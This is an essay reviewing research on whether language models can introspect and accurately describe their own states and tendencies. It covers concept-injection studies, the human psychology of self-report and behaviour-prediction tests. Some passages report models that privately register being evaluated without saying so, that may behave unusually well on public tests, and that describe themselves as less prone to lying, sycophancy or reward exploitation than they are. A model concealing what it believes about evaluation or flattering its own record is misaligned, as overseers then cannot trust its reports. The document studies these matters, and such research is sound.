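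Lindsey ran controls for two simple explanations. The injected vectors did not make "yes" more common on unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", which is evidence against the explanation that injection makes a model answer "yes" to anything. The second explanation is that a model pushed towards the concept of bread reports an injection because doing so lets it mention bread. To test this, Lindsey revised the prompt to invite the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

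A further experiment tested whether models mistake an injected concept for something they have read. Lindsey injected a word while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. All the models performed well above chance on both tasks. In another experiment, injection led models to accept words that the researcher had inserted into their responses, which invites comparison with split-brain patients.

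Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable and dependent on context. When the prompt asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the setup, only 2 of 50 trials suggested any awareness of the injection. The study used few prompts, and models never encounter injection in training. The vectors may also mean more to the model than the intended word. Researchers can check whether a concept was injected and which one it was, but they cannot confirm the details models add, such as that a thought felt "overly intense". Lindsey treats these details as possible confabulation.

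### A signal that the answer leaves out

A 20% success rate could mean that models register few injections, or that they register more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) reports evidence for the second possibility in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results that later passes can use. The researchers injected a concept vector only while the model processed a first exchange, and removed it before asking about the injection. Because the vector was gone and the wording of the first exchange had been fixed in advance, the model could detect the injection only from whatever trace it had left in the stored results.

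The model almost always answered "no". The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The team then used the logit lens, which applies the network's final step to the activations of earlier layers to turn them into word probabilities. After an injection, the probability of "yes" began to rise around layer 48 and approached 100% around layers 58 to 62. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers, so the signal mostly didn't reach the answer.

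The model became much more likely to report an injection when the prompt included a short document explaining how a network carries information from earlier text to later text, along with the abstract of Lindsey's study. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection and to only 0.8% without one. If the document had merely encouraged the model to agree, it would also have caused many more false alarms. With the same description of the test, filler text of equal length, a cheerful passage about gardening and a history of introspection in human psychology all helped much less.

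A model's failure to report an internal state is therefore weak evidence that it lacks access to that state. Shanks and St. John's sensitivity criterion applies here as it does to people. A researcher who had asked this model only one plain question would have concluded that it had no information about the injection.

It is less clear why the document worked. With the document, the model's accuracy was 84% when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely told it that they had fine-tuned its weights towards a concept, compared with 70% when they described the injection correctly. (Accuracy here is the average of the hit rate and the rate of correct denials, so guessing gives 50%.) Accuracy also reached 84% when they asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and the accompanying document was meaningless filler. The document also does not help every model.

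| Model, with the injection described correctly | Accuracy without the document | Accuracy with the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Post-training may suppress models' reports of their internal states, since it often teaches assistants to deny having thoughts or feelings. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, by removing the direction in its activations that drives refusals. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Yet post-training also seems to teach models to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. The base version of Gemma claimed an injection on about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have released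 copies from each stage of training, detection without false alarms first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

Unreported states also occur without any injection. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to translate activations into text and applied it to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, the activations indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated, though it did not say so. These cases do not show whether the model could have reported the belief if asked.

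### What is the model detecting?

Noticing an injection and naming the injected concept may be separate abilities. Naming is the less impressive one, because a network with a bread vector added to it tends to produce the word "bread" whether or not it has detected the injection. Macar and colleagues found that detection and naming in Gemma rely on largely different mechanisms, with naming in later layers. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald likewise argue that models detect that something is wrong but not what it is.

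The Qwen experiments fit this picture only in part. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts, its late layers often favored the number of the injected concept. With the most successful prompt, these layers almost always identified programming, and usually death and truth, but never cats or bread. In the smaller model, the prompts that improved naming also tended to improve detection across the 24 tested, although naming was best under a prompt that left detection at chance. The two larger models showed no significant link. The team accepts that such results show that the injected concept persists, but not that the model recognizes it as injected.

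Singh and colleagues ask whether the detection itself meets their two conditions for introspection, privileged access and second-order computation (a representation of another representation). They first applied the privileged-access condition to an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues that did not use injection. A model read sentences about everyday conduct, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with a label that the researchers had computed from the model's own activations. The model then had to label new sentences. It did well, but simple classifiers that saw only the words, before the network had processed them, did as well or better, so the model may not have needed to read its activations. When the researchers defined the labels by an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to what the sentences meant, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always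 choosing the more common label.

A second test, in which models had to predict whether their stored knowledge or a false statement in the prompt influenced them more, had the same weakness. For Gemma-3-27B, a classifier that saw only names such as "France" and "Rome" was right about the strength of the stored fact 57% of the time, while the model itself was right 48% of the time.

Concept injection avoids this problem because the injected pattern appears nowhere in the text. Singh and colleagues accept that it meets the first condition but doubt that it meets the second. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow too large. The rule would detect many injections, and its reports would be caused by what they describe, but the rule would not represent the activations as its own states. In Lindsey's design, "someone has altered my activations"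 and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so the results cannot show which one a model is responding to.

To separate them, the team added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, like the Claude models, had detected injections with few false alarms on normal trials, but on the new trials they often reported an injected thought when only the prompt was unusual. Given a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Llama mostly chose tampering with its activations, and Qwen mostly chose no interference. Gemma-3-27B reproduced much of Lindsey's result but also failed the three-way test.

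Macar and colleagues partly answer this by tracing the detection in Gemma to particular components. One set, which they call gates, promotes the answer "no" by default. Another set responds to disturbances in many directions and switches the gates off. This counts against the simplest deflationary account, in which some concept vectors happen to point towards "yes". If a single direction were responsible, adding concept A minus concept B or adding B minus A could trigger detection, but not both. For pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, each of the two triggered detection 23.3% of the time. However, a model that detects anomalies in general would be expected to have a circuit like this, so the finding is compatible with the explanation that Singh and colleagues prefer.

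In a narrower reply, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-72B, which almost never reported an injection in Singh and colleagues' tests, reached 79% to 94% accuracy in the *Latent Introspection* experiments when the prompt included any of the documents. They do not claim second-order computation, and they leave open whether the hidden signal in the middle layers could distinguish tampering from an odd prompt. Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models lack introspection. They expect that training could teach a model to separate the two kinds of interference, and they could not run their test on the Claude models that Lindsey studied.

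Their objection matters less if we only want a warning that something unusual is happening inside a model. It matters a good deal for self-report more broadly, because a model that cannot distinguish a strange instruction from a change to its own processing cannot report much about either.

The broadest review so far, Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (2026), is skeptical. Shiller repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models, examined how models' habit of denying mental states affects their answers, and tested how much of the evidence could be explained without introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors account for much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it. The strongest candidates for introspection are models that outsiders cannot inspect, so Shiller puts the burden of proof on the companies that can.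 Shiller's skepticism seems right for open models, where researchers have been able to test other explanations. For the largest Claude models, the question is unresolved because the people with access have not published a three-way test like the one above.

### From a passing state to a lasting disposition

Pearson-Vogel's team argues in *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* that if models can detect injected patterns, it stands to reason that they can also access patterns that arise naturally. That does not follow if the mechanism is an anomaly detector, because ordinary states are not anomalies. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers some support for the inference. It found that the components responsible for detecting anomalies were also responsible for reporting signals that arose inside the model without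 injection, although this was after the model had been fine-tuned for the task.

A learned disposition is an even harder case. An anomaly detector could notice an injected concept because it differs from what the network would otherwise have computed. But a preference for gambles that comes from fine-tuning is part of how the network now normally works, so the detector would have nothing to compare it with unless it had somehow kept a baseline from before the fine-tuning. The experiment in which Qwen was told that its weights had been fine-tuned doesn't show that a model can detect such a preference, because those trials also used an injected concept. Qwen's correct answers show only that it could notice the intervention without an accurate description of it.

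Bozoukov and colleagues showed that adding a fixed vector to a model's activations can be enough to make it describe itself accurately as risk-seeking. A disposition produced this way closely resembles an injected concept, because the vector is in effect a permanent concept injection. Lindsey, discussing a similar result by Wang and colleagues, suggests that models' awareness of their tendencies may come partly from a mechanism like the one that detects injected thoughts. But the self-description looks more like naming an injected concept than detecting one. A vector that pushes the model towards risk may produce the phrase "risk-seeking" for the same reason that a bread vector produces "bread", without anything in the network registering the push. A model could therefore describe a disposition correctly even if it failed every detection test, and passing them all would not guarantee that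 it described its dispositions well.

Tests of what models know about grammar come closer to implicit learning, because this knowledge is lasting and models acquire it from examples. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared two measures in 21 open models. The first was the probability that a model assigns to each of two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not:

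D = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

A positive D means the model is more likely to produce the first sentence than the second. This directly measures what the model has learned, since it is trained to produce likely text. The second measure, M, is how strongly the model favors the first sentence when asked which is better English, or whether each is acceptable. If a model uses its own knowledge to answer, its M should follow its own D more closely than any other model's D.

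Because similar models give similar answers, the team included some that were nearly identical, such as copies of the same OLMo model that had started training from different random numbers. They then tested whether a model predicted itself better than similarity alone would explain.

Song and colleagues found that models judged grammar well, whether measured by their answers to direct questions or by the probabilities they assigned to sentences. But these answers and probabilities were only weakly related even within one model, with correlations that never exceeded 0.25. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. The same was true when models were asked which of two words better continued a text, both for ordinary prose and for random strings of words. The result also held for larger models, though Song and colleagues note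 that closed models might behave differently, and the study did not include the Claude models that did best in the injection experiments.

When linguists ask speakers whether a sentence sounds right, they rely on judgments like those of Reber's participants and assume that speakers draw on the same knowledge they use to talk. Song and colleagues found no sign that this holds for models. Models answer questions about grammar well, but their answers seem to draw at least partly on something other than the knowledge they use to produce sentences. An accurate answer about a learned regularity therefore does not by itself show that a model drew on what it learned.

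In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) found that current Claude and OpenAI models similarly lack knowledge of other lasting facts about themselves. The models know which family they belong to, but not their size or version unless the prompt tells them. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own ability, and models barely changed their estimates even when they could use the web and run code to test themselves. These experiments were quick, but their results fit the rest of the evidence. Solving very large numbers of hard problems in training had taught the models little about how good they were. Variengien suggests that the models' beliefs about themselves may come more from training text about earlier models than from anything they have done.

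## Where do a model's words about itself come from?

Variengien suggests that models take their beliefs about themselves from text about earlier models. This would explain how a model can describe itself fluently while knowing little about itself. Psychologists in the 1970s reached a similar conclusion about people. People asked why they like a colleague or picked a product usually have an answer, but experiments can show that the answer leaves out a real cause.

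### People's reasons and a bystander's guesses

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed earlier experiments of this kind and added several of their own. In one, 81 psychology students memorized a list of word pairs and then took a word-association test. The researchers had chosen some of the pairs to steer the answers. For example, they expected students who had memorized "ocean-moon" to be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Eight such pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers on average, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but when asked why they had given an answer, they almost never mentioned a pair. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

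When the researchers raised the possibility, about a third of the students agreed that the word pairs had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that even these students had noticed an effect. For each target word, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number the pair had influenced. The result ranged from 0% to 244%, so for some words nobody reported the influence, while for others more students reported one than were estimated to have been influenced.

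In another experiment, 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because shoppers tend to wait to choose until they have seen everything. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions with a theory about what usually causes what. If a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, he may have just asked himself why people enjoy parties. The only private information he used might be that his worst enemies weren't there.

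If this account is right, an outsider with the same theory should give the same reasons and be right and wrong in the same cases. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving women a file on an applicant for a crisis counselor job. Five details varied between versions of the file, including whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how each detail had affected each rating. The researchers measured the real effects by comparing ratings from different versions. A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, guessed how such details would affect someone's judgment.

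The table gives the correlations. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rating of the applicant | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Likability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Each correlation rests on only five details, so the exact values mean little, but the pattern is clear. The readers' reports closely matched the guesses of observers who had read nothing. The reports were accurate only about intelligence, where everyone knows that an academic record should count and spilled coffee should not. The observers' guesses were just as accurate there, correlating at 0.98 with the real effects.

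Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has just a general description of the situation. They suggested applying this standard to research on experts. For example, a stockbroker's account of how much weight they give to a company's earnings should predict their own decisions better than their account of how a colleague weighs earnings does. Nisbett and Wilson called such comparisons "causal theory controls", and the observer controls in research on language models follow the same logic.

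### How far the claim reaches

This work's claim concerns only the causes of judgments and behavior, though people sometimes cite it as proof that introspection is worthless. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own history, what they are paying attention to and what they are sensing, and that they know more than any observer about their emotions, evaluations and plans. They also admit weaknesses in their experiments. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. Shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A student who said "my mother uses Tide" may have been partly right, because the word pair might have worked only on people who already knew the brand well.

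Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, made harsher criticisms. They argued that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute, had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and had used the wrong statistical tests in several studies. When Smith and Miller reanalyzed the data on the job applicant, they found clear evidence that the readers had access to what had influenced them. They recommended that researchers study when people have such access rather than whether they have it.

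The most developed answer came from Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They held that people can report information they attended to, as long as it is still in short-term memory or they can retrieve it. If they never attended to it, they have to infer an answer. On this view, participants in many of the experiments in the 1977 review were bound to answer with theories. Some experiments left a delay between the task and the question. Others used questions that people could answer without remembering anything, such as why they supposed they had accepted more electric shock than average. Some required a comparison with people in a different experimental group, which participants could not have made during the task.

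Ericsson and Simon also collected cases in which reports were highly accurate. In one card-sorting experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another experiment, people described after a learning task what they had based their responses on, and their descriptions accounted for more than 90% of the responses. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ericsson and Simon point out that the private facts Nisbett and Wilson accept people can know are the same ones people can report under Ericsson and Simon's model.

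The psychologist Nick Chater takes a more sweeping view. In *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, he argues that people have no stable beliefs and desires to look at, and that they invent their reasons when asked. His main example is an experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues. People chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the card they had rejected. Most did not notice and confidently justified a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising earrings that were not in the picture they had chosen. In a comment on the article, Shubham Sharma cites a 2013 version of the experiment in which a trained interviewer first guided people back to the moment of choice. They then detected about 80% of the switches, up from the usual 20%. Such a large improvement is hard to explain if people had nothing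 to remember, and Ericsson and Simon would expect it from a better question.

The human evidence therefore suggests only that when people have to name an influence they did not attend to, they tend to give the reason a bystander would give.

### What training rewards

A person can check a theory about themselves against some private facts, as the partygoer does by looking for enemies on the guest list. A model describing itself in a fresh context has much less to check against. It has no memory of past choices, and the previous sections found only patchy evidence that it can read its own activations. It can, however, draw on an enormous amount of text that people have written.

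In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict text that already exists. For each word, the training procedure tries to reduce

L = −log p(next word | text so far)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the word that really came next. Suppose the text is a novel in which a character says, "I never gamble." The model does well if it expects the word "gamble". Whether the model itself would take a gamble has no effect on L. Over trillions of words, this procedure rewards a model for learning how people describe themselves and what kind of person tends to say what. More recent text also covers AI assistants, including how they behave and how they talk about themselves.

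*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), by Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar, adds that preference training does not reward accuracy about the model's own tendencies either. Someone comparing the replies "I would never give in to pressure" and "I would give in about 30% of the time" will rarely have measured how often the model gives in, so they may choose the more appealing reply.

A model's self-descriptions can be accurate even when training doesn't reward accuracy. Fine-tuning can push a model's choices and its self-descriptions in the same direction, which makes the self-descriptions accurate as a by-product. This seems to have happened in the work of Bozoukov and colleagues.

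Sarkar (2024) went further in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* and ruled out self-explanation altogether. Sarkar argued that when a user asks a model to explain an answer, the explanation is just the result of running the model again. If that second run has no access to the weights and activations behind the first, it cannot describe how they produced the answer. Sarkar proposed calling such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to explain.

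The argument depends on that "if", which later experiments have undermined. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues showed that a model's state in an earlier exchange can leave a trace that affects a later answer, and Guo and colleagues trained a model whose explanations followed its behavior as it changed. Sarkar's account still reasonably describes what happens by default. A model can produce a convincing explanation without using any information about how it reached its answer, because its training text contains so many explanations to imitate.

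### Carrying the one

The clearest example comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which looked inside Claude as it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Several computations ran in parallel. One estimated the total, while another worked out the last digit exactly. Later parts of the network combined the two results. If the estimate is in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95.

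When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method that children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5. Anthropic suggests that Claude may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without such guidance.

Nisbett and Wilson found the same thing in people. Claude gives the explanation that a schoolteacher, or another model that knew nothing about Claude's activations, would give. It is a good theory of how people add, but it does not describe how Claude added.

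Ericsson and Simon's work helps show where the comparison with people breaks down. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by carrying has to keep the 1 in mind while they work, so they can report it. Quick, automatic steps leave no such memory, and people often admit this. Nisbett and Wilson mention that people asked how they came up with their mother's maiden name usually say that it just came to them. Claude's addition was closer to this kind of recall than to arithmetic on paper, because it happened entirely inside the network, with no steps written in the context. Yet Claude gave the kind of explanation that suits arithmetic on paper, as people usually do when they write about addition.

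The internal evidence has limits. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the full study behind the example, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku through a more interpretable copy that only approximates the original. The researchers checked their findings by changing activations in the original model. They report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured a small part of what the model was doing. The example is also a single sum in a single model, which is a narrow basis for a general claim.

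Research on other models broadly supports the finding but also complicates it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found the same kinds of components in Llama 3.1 8B, with some neurons tracking the last digit of a sum and others its tens digit. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that three mid-sized models add using a method that isn't taught in school. They represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add them by manipulating those helices.

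*MIB* (2025), a set of tests for methods of interpreting models, includes a direct search for the carried 1. The researchers copied activations from one sum into another to see whether they could make a carry appear or disappear. This failed completely with random pairs of sums. It had seemed to work in their first examples, but there the carry always went with a particular change in the tens digit of the answer, so they had probably copied the tens digit rather than the carry.

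Some models do represent carries when they add longer numbers. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studied small open models that added three numbers of ten or more digits. Their activations contained information about the carry into a column, which became clear at about the same depth in the network as the plain sum of that column. A model's description of carrying may therefore be partly right, depending on the addition problem. Even so, these models seem to compute the carry and the column sum together, while the schoolbook method works through the columns from right to left.

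A false explanation of this kind may still report some steps accurately. In a contrasting case from Anthropic, Claude wrote out its working for the square root of 0.64, and the researchers found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, in its activations. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, it sometimes described a calculation but the researchers found no trace of it. Both explanations read equally well, because a model can write plausible mathematical working without having done the calculation.

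### Asking models how they will behave

The addition example concerns a single answer, but Blandfort and Pawar applied the logic of Nisbett and Wilson's observers to broader tendencies. Their nine behavioral tests covered demographic bias, giving in to users who push back, knowledge of exam subjects, exploiting a flawed scoring system, lying under pressure and several kinds of misconduct by models acting as agents. They ran the tests on twelve model entries from six companies. Six entries were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with its reasoning mode on and off.

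Each test has a number of conditions, and the researchers measured a rate for each one. In the pushback test, a condition is an exam subject such as law or physics. The model answers a question correctly, the user insists on a different answer, and the rate is how often the model abandons its own. The researchers then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between predictions and measurements:

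r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here pᵢ is the predicted rate for condition i, yᵢ is the measured rate, and p̄ and ȳ are their averages. An invented model with four subjects shows how the measure works.

| Subject | Measured rate of giving in | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| History | 40% | 30% | 50% |
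| Physics | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Mathematics | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Average | 30% | 15% | 35% |

For the model's predictions about itself, the top of the fraction is 800 and the bottom is √(500 × 2,000), or 1,000, so r is 0.8. The predictions are roughly right about where the model gives in most, although they put history above law. Its predictions about AI in general are all 20 points higher, and because correlation ignores such a shift, r is again 0.8. The two sets of predictions are equally informative about where this model gives in, and asking about the model itself only made the numbers lower. If the model had answered 0% for every subject, its predictions would not have ranked the subjects, and the researchers would have scored them as zero.

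The real results were much weaker than 0.8, but they showed the same pattern. The table gives average correlations across models and tests.

| What the predicting model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about capable AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

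When a model was given only a description, its account of itself was almost useless. The account improved when the model could read the exact questions, but so did its account of AI agents in general. The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error, so asking about AI agents in general instead of the model itself made no detectable difference. The average of other models' self-reports was a better guide to the model than its own self-report.

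An average of several answers is less noisy than a single answer and would probably do better for that reason alone, so the 0.35 does not show that other models have better information about a model than it has about itself. A fairer comparison is whether one model's answers fit its own behavior better than they fit other models' behavior. Blandfort and Pawar found a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behavior and 0.25 with the behavior of the others. If models had much information specific to themselves, that difference should have been larger.

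The study's best predictor of a model's behavior was the average of the other models' measured behavior, with a correlation of 0.53. It predicted behavior better than asking any model did. AI assistants share much of their behavior, so a model with a decent theory of how assistants behave can sound as if it knows itself.

Models consistently rated themselves more favorably than AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, they estimated their own rates as 15 percentage points lower when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had the exact questions. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is desirable, they estimated their own rates as higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, so it is less secure than the comparisons they had planned. The pattern makes a model's claim that it would not do something harmful poor evidence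 of how it would act.

Some of the failure may come from denial rather than ignorance. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would give in to users 0% of the time, and made the same prediction about AI assistants in general. When models were asked only which of two situations they would be more likely to misbehave in, the average correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.22. This is the better question by Shanks and St. John's sensitivity criterion. But a technique from surveys on embarrassing topics, in which respondents say how many items on a list apply to them but not which ones, revealed nothing in the small models tested.

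The study tests some kinds of self-knowledge better than others. A model cannot show knowledge of itself where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there is to know with

1 − (r_pool / c)²

where r_pool is the correlation between the model's behavior and the average behavior of the others, and c is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. The result was only about 0.04 for the knowledge test, since models mostly find the same subjects hard. It reached about 0.97 for tests in which a model plays an airline's customer service agent. Failure there should tell us most. Unfortunately, those tests have only seven conditions per model, and the predicting model sees how a conversation begins but not how it develops. The test of demographic bias is a better compromise, with plenty of variation between models and 33 conditions. Models with the exact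 questions scored 0.26 on it whether the question was about themselves or about AI agents in general.

The correlations also measure only whether a model can tell in which situations it behaves worse, not whether it can tell that it behaves worse overall than other models. A model that knew it was unusually timid, but not which subjects made it timid, would score zero. This may partly explain why fine-tuned models can call themselves risk-seeking while the models in this study seem to know so little about themselves. "Risk-seeking" is a single label for an overall tendency, which fine-tuning had made extreme.

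The study also doesn't quite rule out specific self-knowledge. After the researchers accounted for the average behavior of other models, predictions from the exact questions still added a little information, with a correlation of 0.12. That could reflect some self-knowledge or careful reading of the questions. The large models did not clearly do better than the small ones, but the margin of error was wide enough to hide a modest improvement. Models might also have recognized the public tests and behaved unusually well on them. Fine-tuning a model on its own record taught it only narrow predictions and changed the behavior it was learning to predict.

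### People also learn to describe themselves

If a model's self-descriptions are unreliable because it learned them from others, people's should be unreliable too. Several psychologists have argued that people also learn to talk about their own minds from others. B. F. Skinner pointed out in the 1940s that nobody can teach a child the word "pain" by pointing at a pain, since only the child feels it. Adults must rely on public signs, such as a fall or a cry. Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s that people often work out their own attitudes from their behavior, much as an onlooker would. Nisbett and Wilson took up Bem's remark that if participants' reports are no different from observers', there is no need to assume that participants draw on "a fount of privileged knowledge".

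Alison Gopnik argued from studies of young children that they understand their own beliefs through the same developing theory that they apply to other people. A three-year-old who opens a candy box and finds pencils will often claim to have thought all along that it contained pencils, and will expect another child to think so too. Cecilia Heyes has more recently argued that cultures pass on ways of thinking about minds, including one's own, much as they pass on reading.

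People learn their words from other people, and they can still say truthfully that they are hungry. This is a good objection to any argument that rests only on where a model's words come from.

The important difference is that people correct a child's words about itself, whereas nobody compares a model's words with its state during pretraining. A parent who says "you're tired" to a child rubbing its eyes is talking about that child at that moment. If the child denies it and then falls asleep at dinner, the parent can point this out the next day. Thousands of such exchanges tie the words to the child's own states, although the words came from someone else. In pretraining, a model learns the words from text about other people and other systems. Most of that text is older than the model, and what people write about the model after using it usually becomes training material for its successors.

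A model in a fresh context also mostly can't learn about itself the way Bem says people do, by observing its past behavior, because it has none to observe. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models a record of their past behavior, the models still predicted their own behavior no better than an outside model did. This is roughly what Bem's theory predicts, since it treats the person as one more observer.

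Correction helps people less when the cause of their behavior is hidden. A parent can't see that a word pair brought a detergent to mind or that a product's position on a table affected a choice. Nisbett and Wilson describe an insomniac who blames stress. If the insomniac then sleeps well during the worst week of their life, they can keep the theory by deciding that the stress must have exhausted them. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be accurate mainly where a culture says clearly what should influence a decision and keeps checking that it does, as with university admissions officers or car mechanics.

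The comparison between people and models is therefore strongest for hidden causes, about which both can offer little more than a plausible theory. It is weaker for states with outward signs, such as hunger or tiredness. People learned to report these with help that the model never had, so their ability to do it is no reason to think that a model can report its own states.

After pretraining, developers correct what a model says about itself, and they can see far more of its behavior than a parent sees of a child's. But they mostly teach the model how an assistant should describe itself, which includes denying thoughts and feelings. For their corrections to work like a parent's, they would have to measure what the model does and then train its reports to match.

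## What changes when self-report can be trained with known answers?

Psychologists can correct people about the hidden causes of their behavior little better than parents can, because even in a laboratory they know what they taught a participant but not what the participant learned. In the artificial-grammar experiments, for example, correcting participants' reports to match the grammar's rules would have trained many of them to describe something they had not learned.

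Language models remove much of this difficulty. A researcher can choose a disposition, write a true description of it and fine-tune a model to have it. To check what the model actually learned, the researcher can record thousands of its choices, each in a fresh context, without fatigue or memory of earlier trials affecting the results. The researcher can then train the model's self-reports, using the description or the recorded choices as the correct answers. This training can make the reports much more accurate, but it is harder to tell whether the model has gained access to its own dispositions or has learned what a right answer usually looks like.

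### Training people to report on themselves

People can receive this kind of correction when someone else can measure what they are reporting. Confidence is a good example, because an experimenter knows whether each answer was right. Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, gave 61 people eight training sessions of 270 trials each. On every trial, participants chose which of two images had brighter lines and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The computer kept adjusting the brightness so that everyone was right about 75% of the time. A control group of 32 earned points for the difficulty they had reached. The other 29 earned points for confidence that matched their accuracy, according to this rule:

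score = 1 − (a − p)²

Here a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the confidence rating converted to a probability, so ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A rating of 4 scores 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, while a rating of 2 scores 0.56 if right and 0.89 if wrong.

Participants who received feedback on their confidence became better calibrated than the control group. The improvement carried over to images and a memory task that they had not trained on. Earlier attempts to train this ability had mixed results.

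A higher score does not always mean better self-knowledge. A participant who is right 75% of the time and rates every answer 3 will average 0.81, while one who is equally accurate and rates every answer 2 will average 0.64, even though neither can tell which answers were right. Carpenter and colleagues also measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, adjusting for how well people did the task. Participants improved on that measure and also changed their general level of confidence.

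Biofeedback raises the same problem. In *Interoceptive training impacts the neural circuit of the anterior insula cortex*, people heard ten tones and judged whether they were in time with their heartbeat or 300 milliseconds late. A pulse meter on a finger supplied the answer, so they learned at once whether they were right. *Does contingent biofeedback improve cardiac interoception?* describes a 2019 experiment by Meyerholz and colleagues in which 20 minutes of feedback greatly improved people's ability to count their own heartbeats. But anyone who knows their usual heart rate can give a good count without feeling their heartbeat. Results from brain-based feedback are less clear. In *Real-time fMRI neurofeedback boosts heartbeat perception by modulating insula activation pattern*, heartbeat perception improved in the group given real feedback and not in the group given sham feedback, but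 the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

A model could pass a test of trained self-report by learning a fact about itself instead of detecting anything, just as a person could report their heart rate from memory.

### Reporting random preferences

Plunkett and colleagues designed an experiment in which common sense could not supply the answers. They paired 100 characters with 100 kinds of decision. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options in each decision differed on five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character always chose the option with the higher score:

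S(o) = Σ wᵢ × oᵢ

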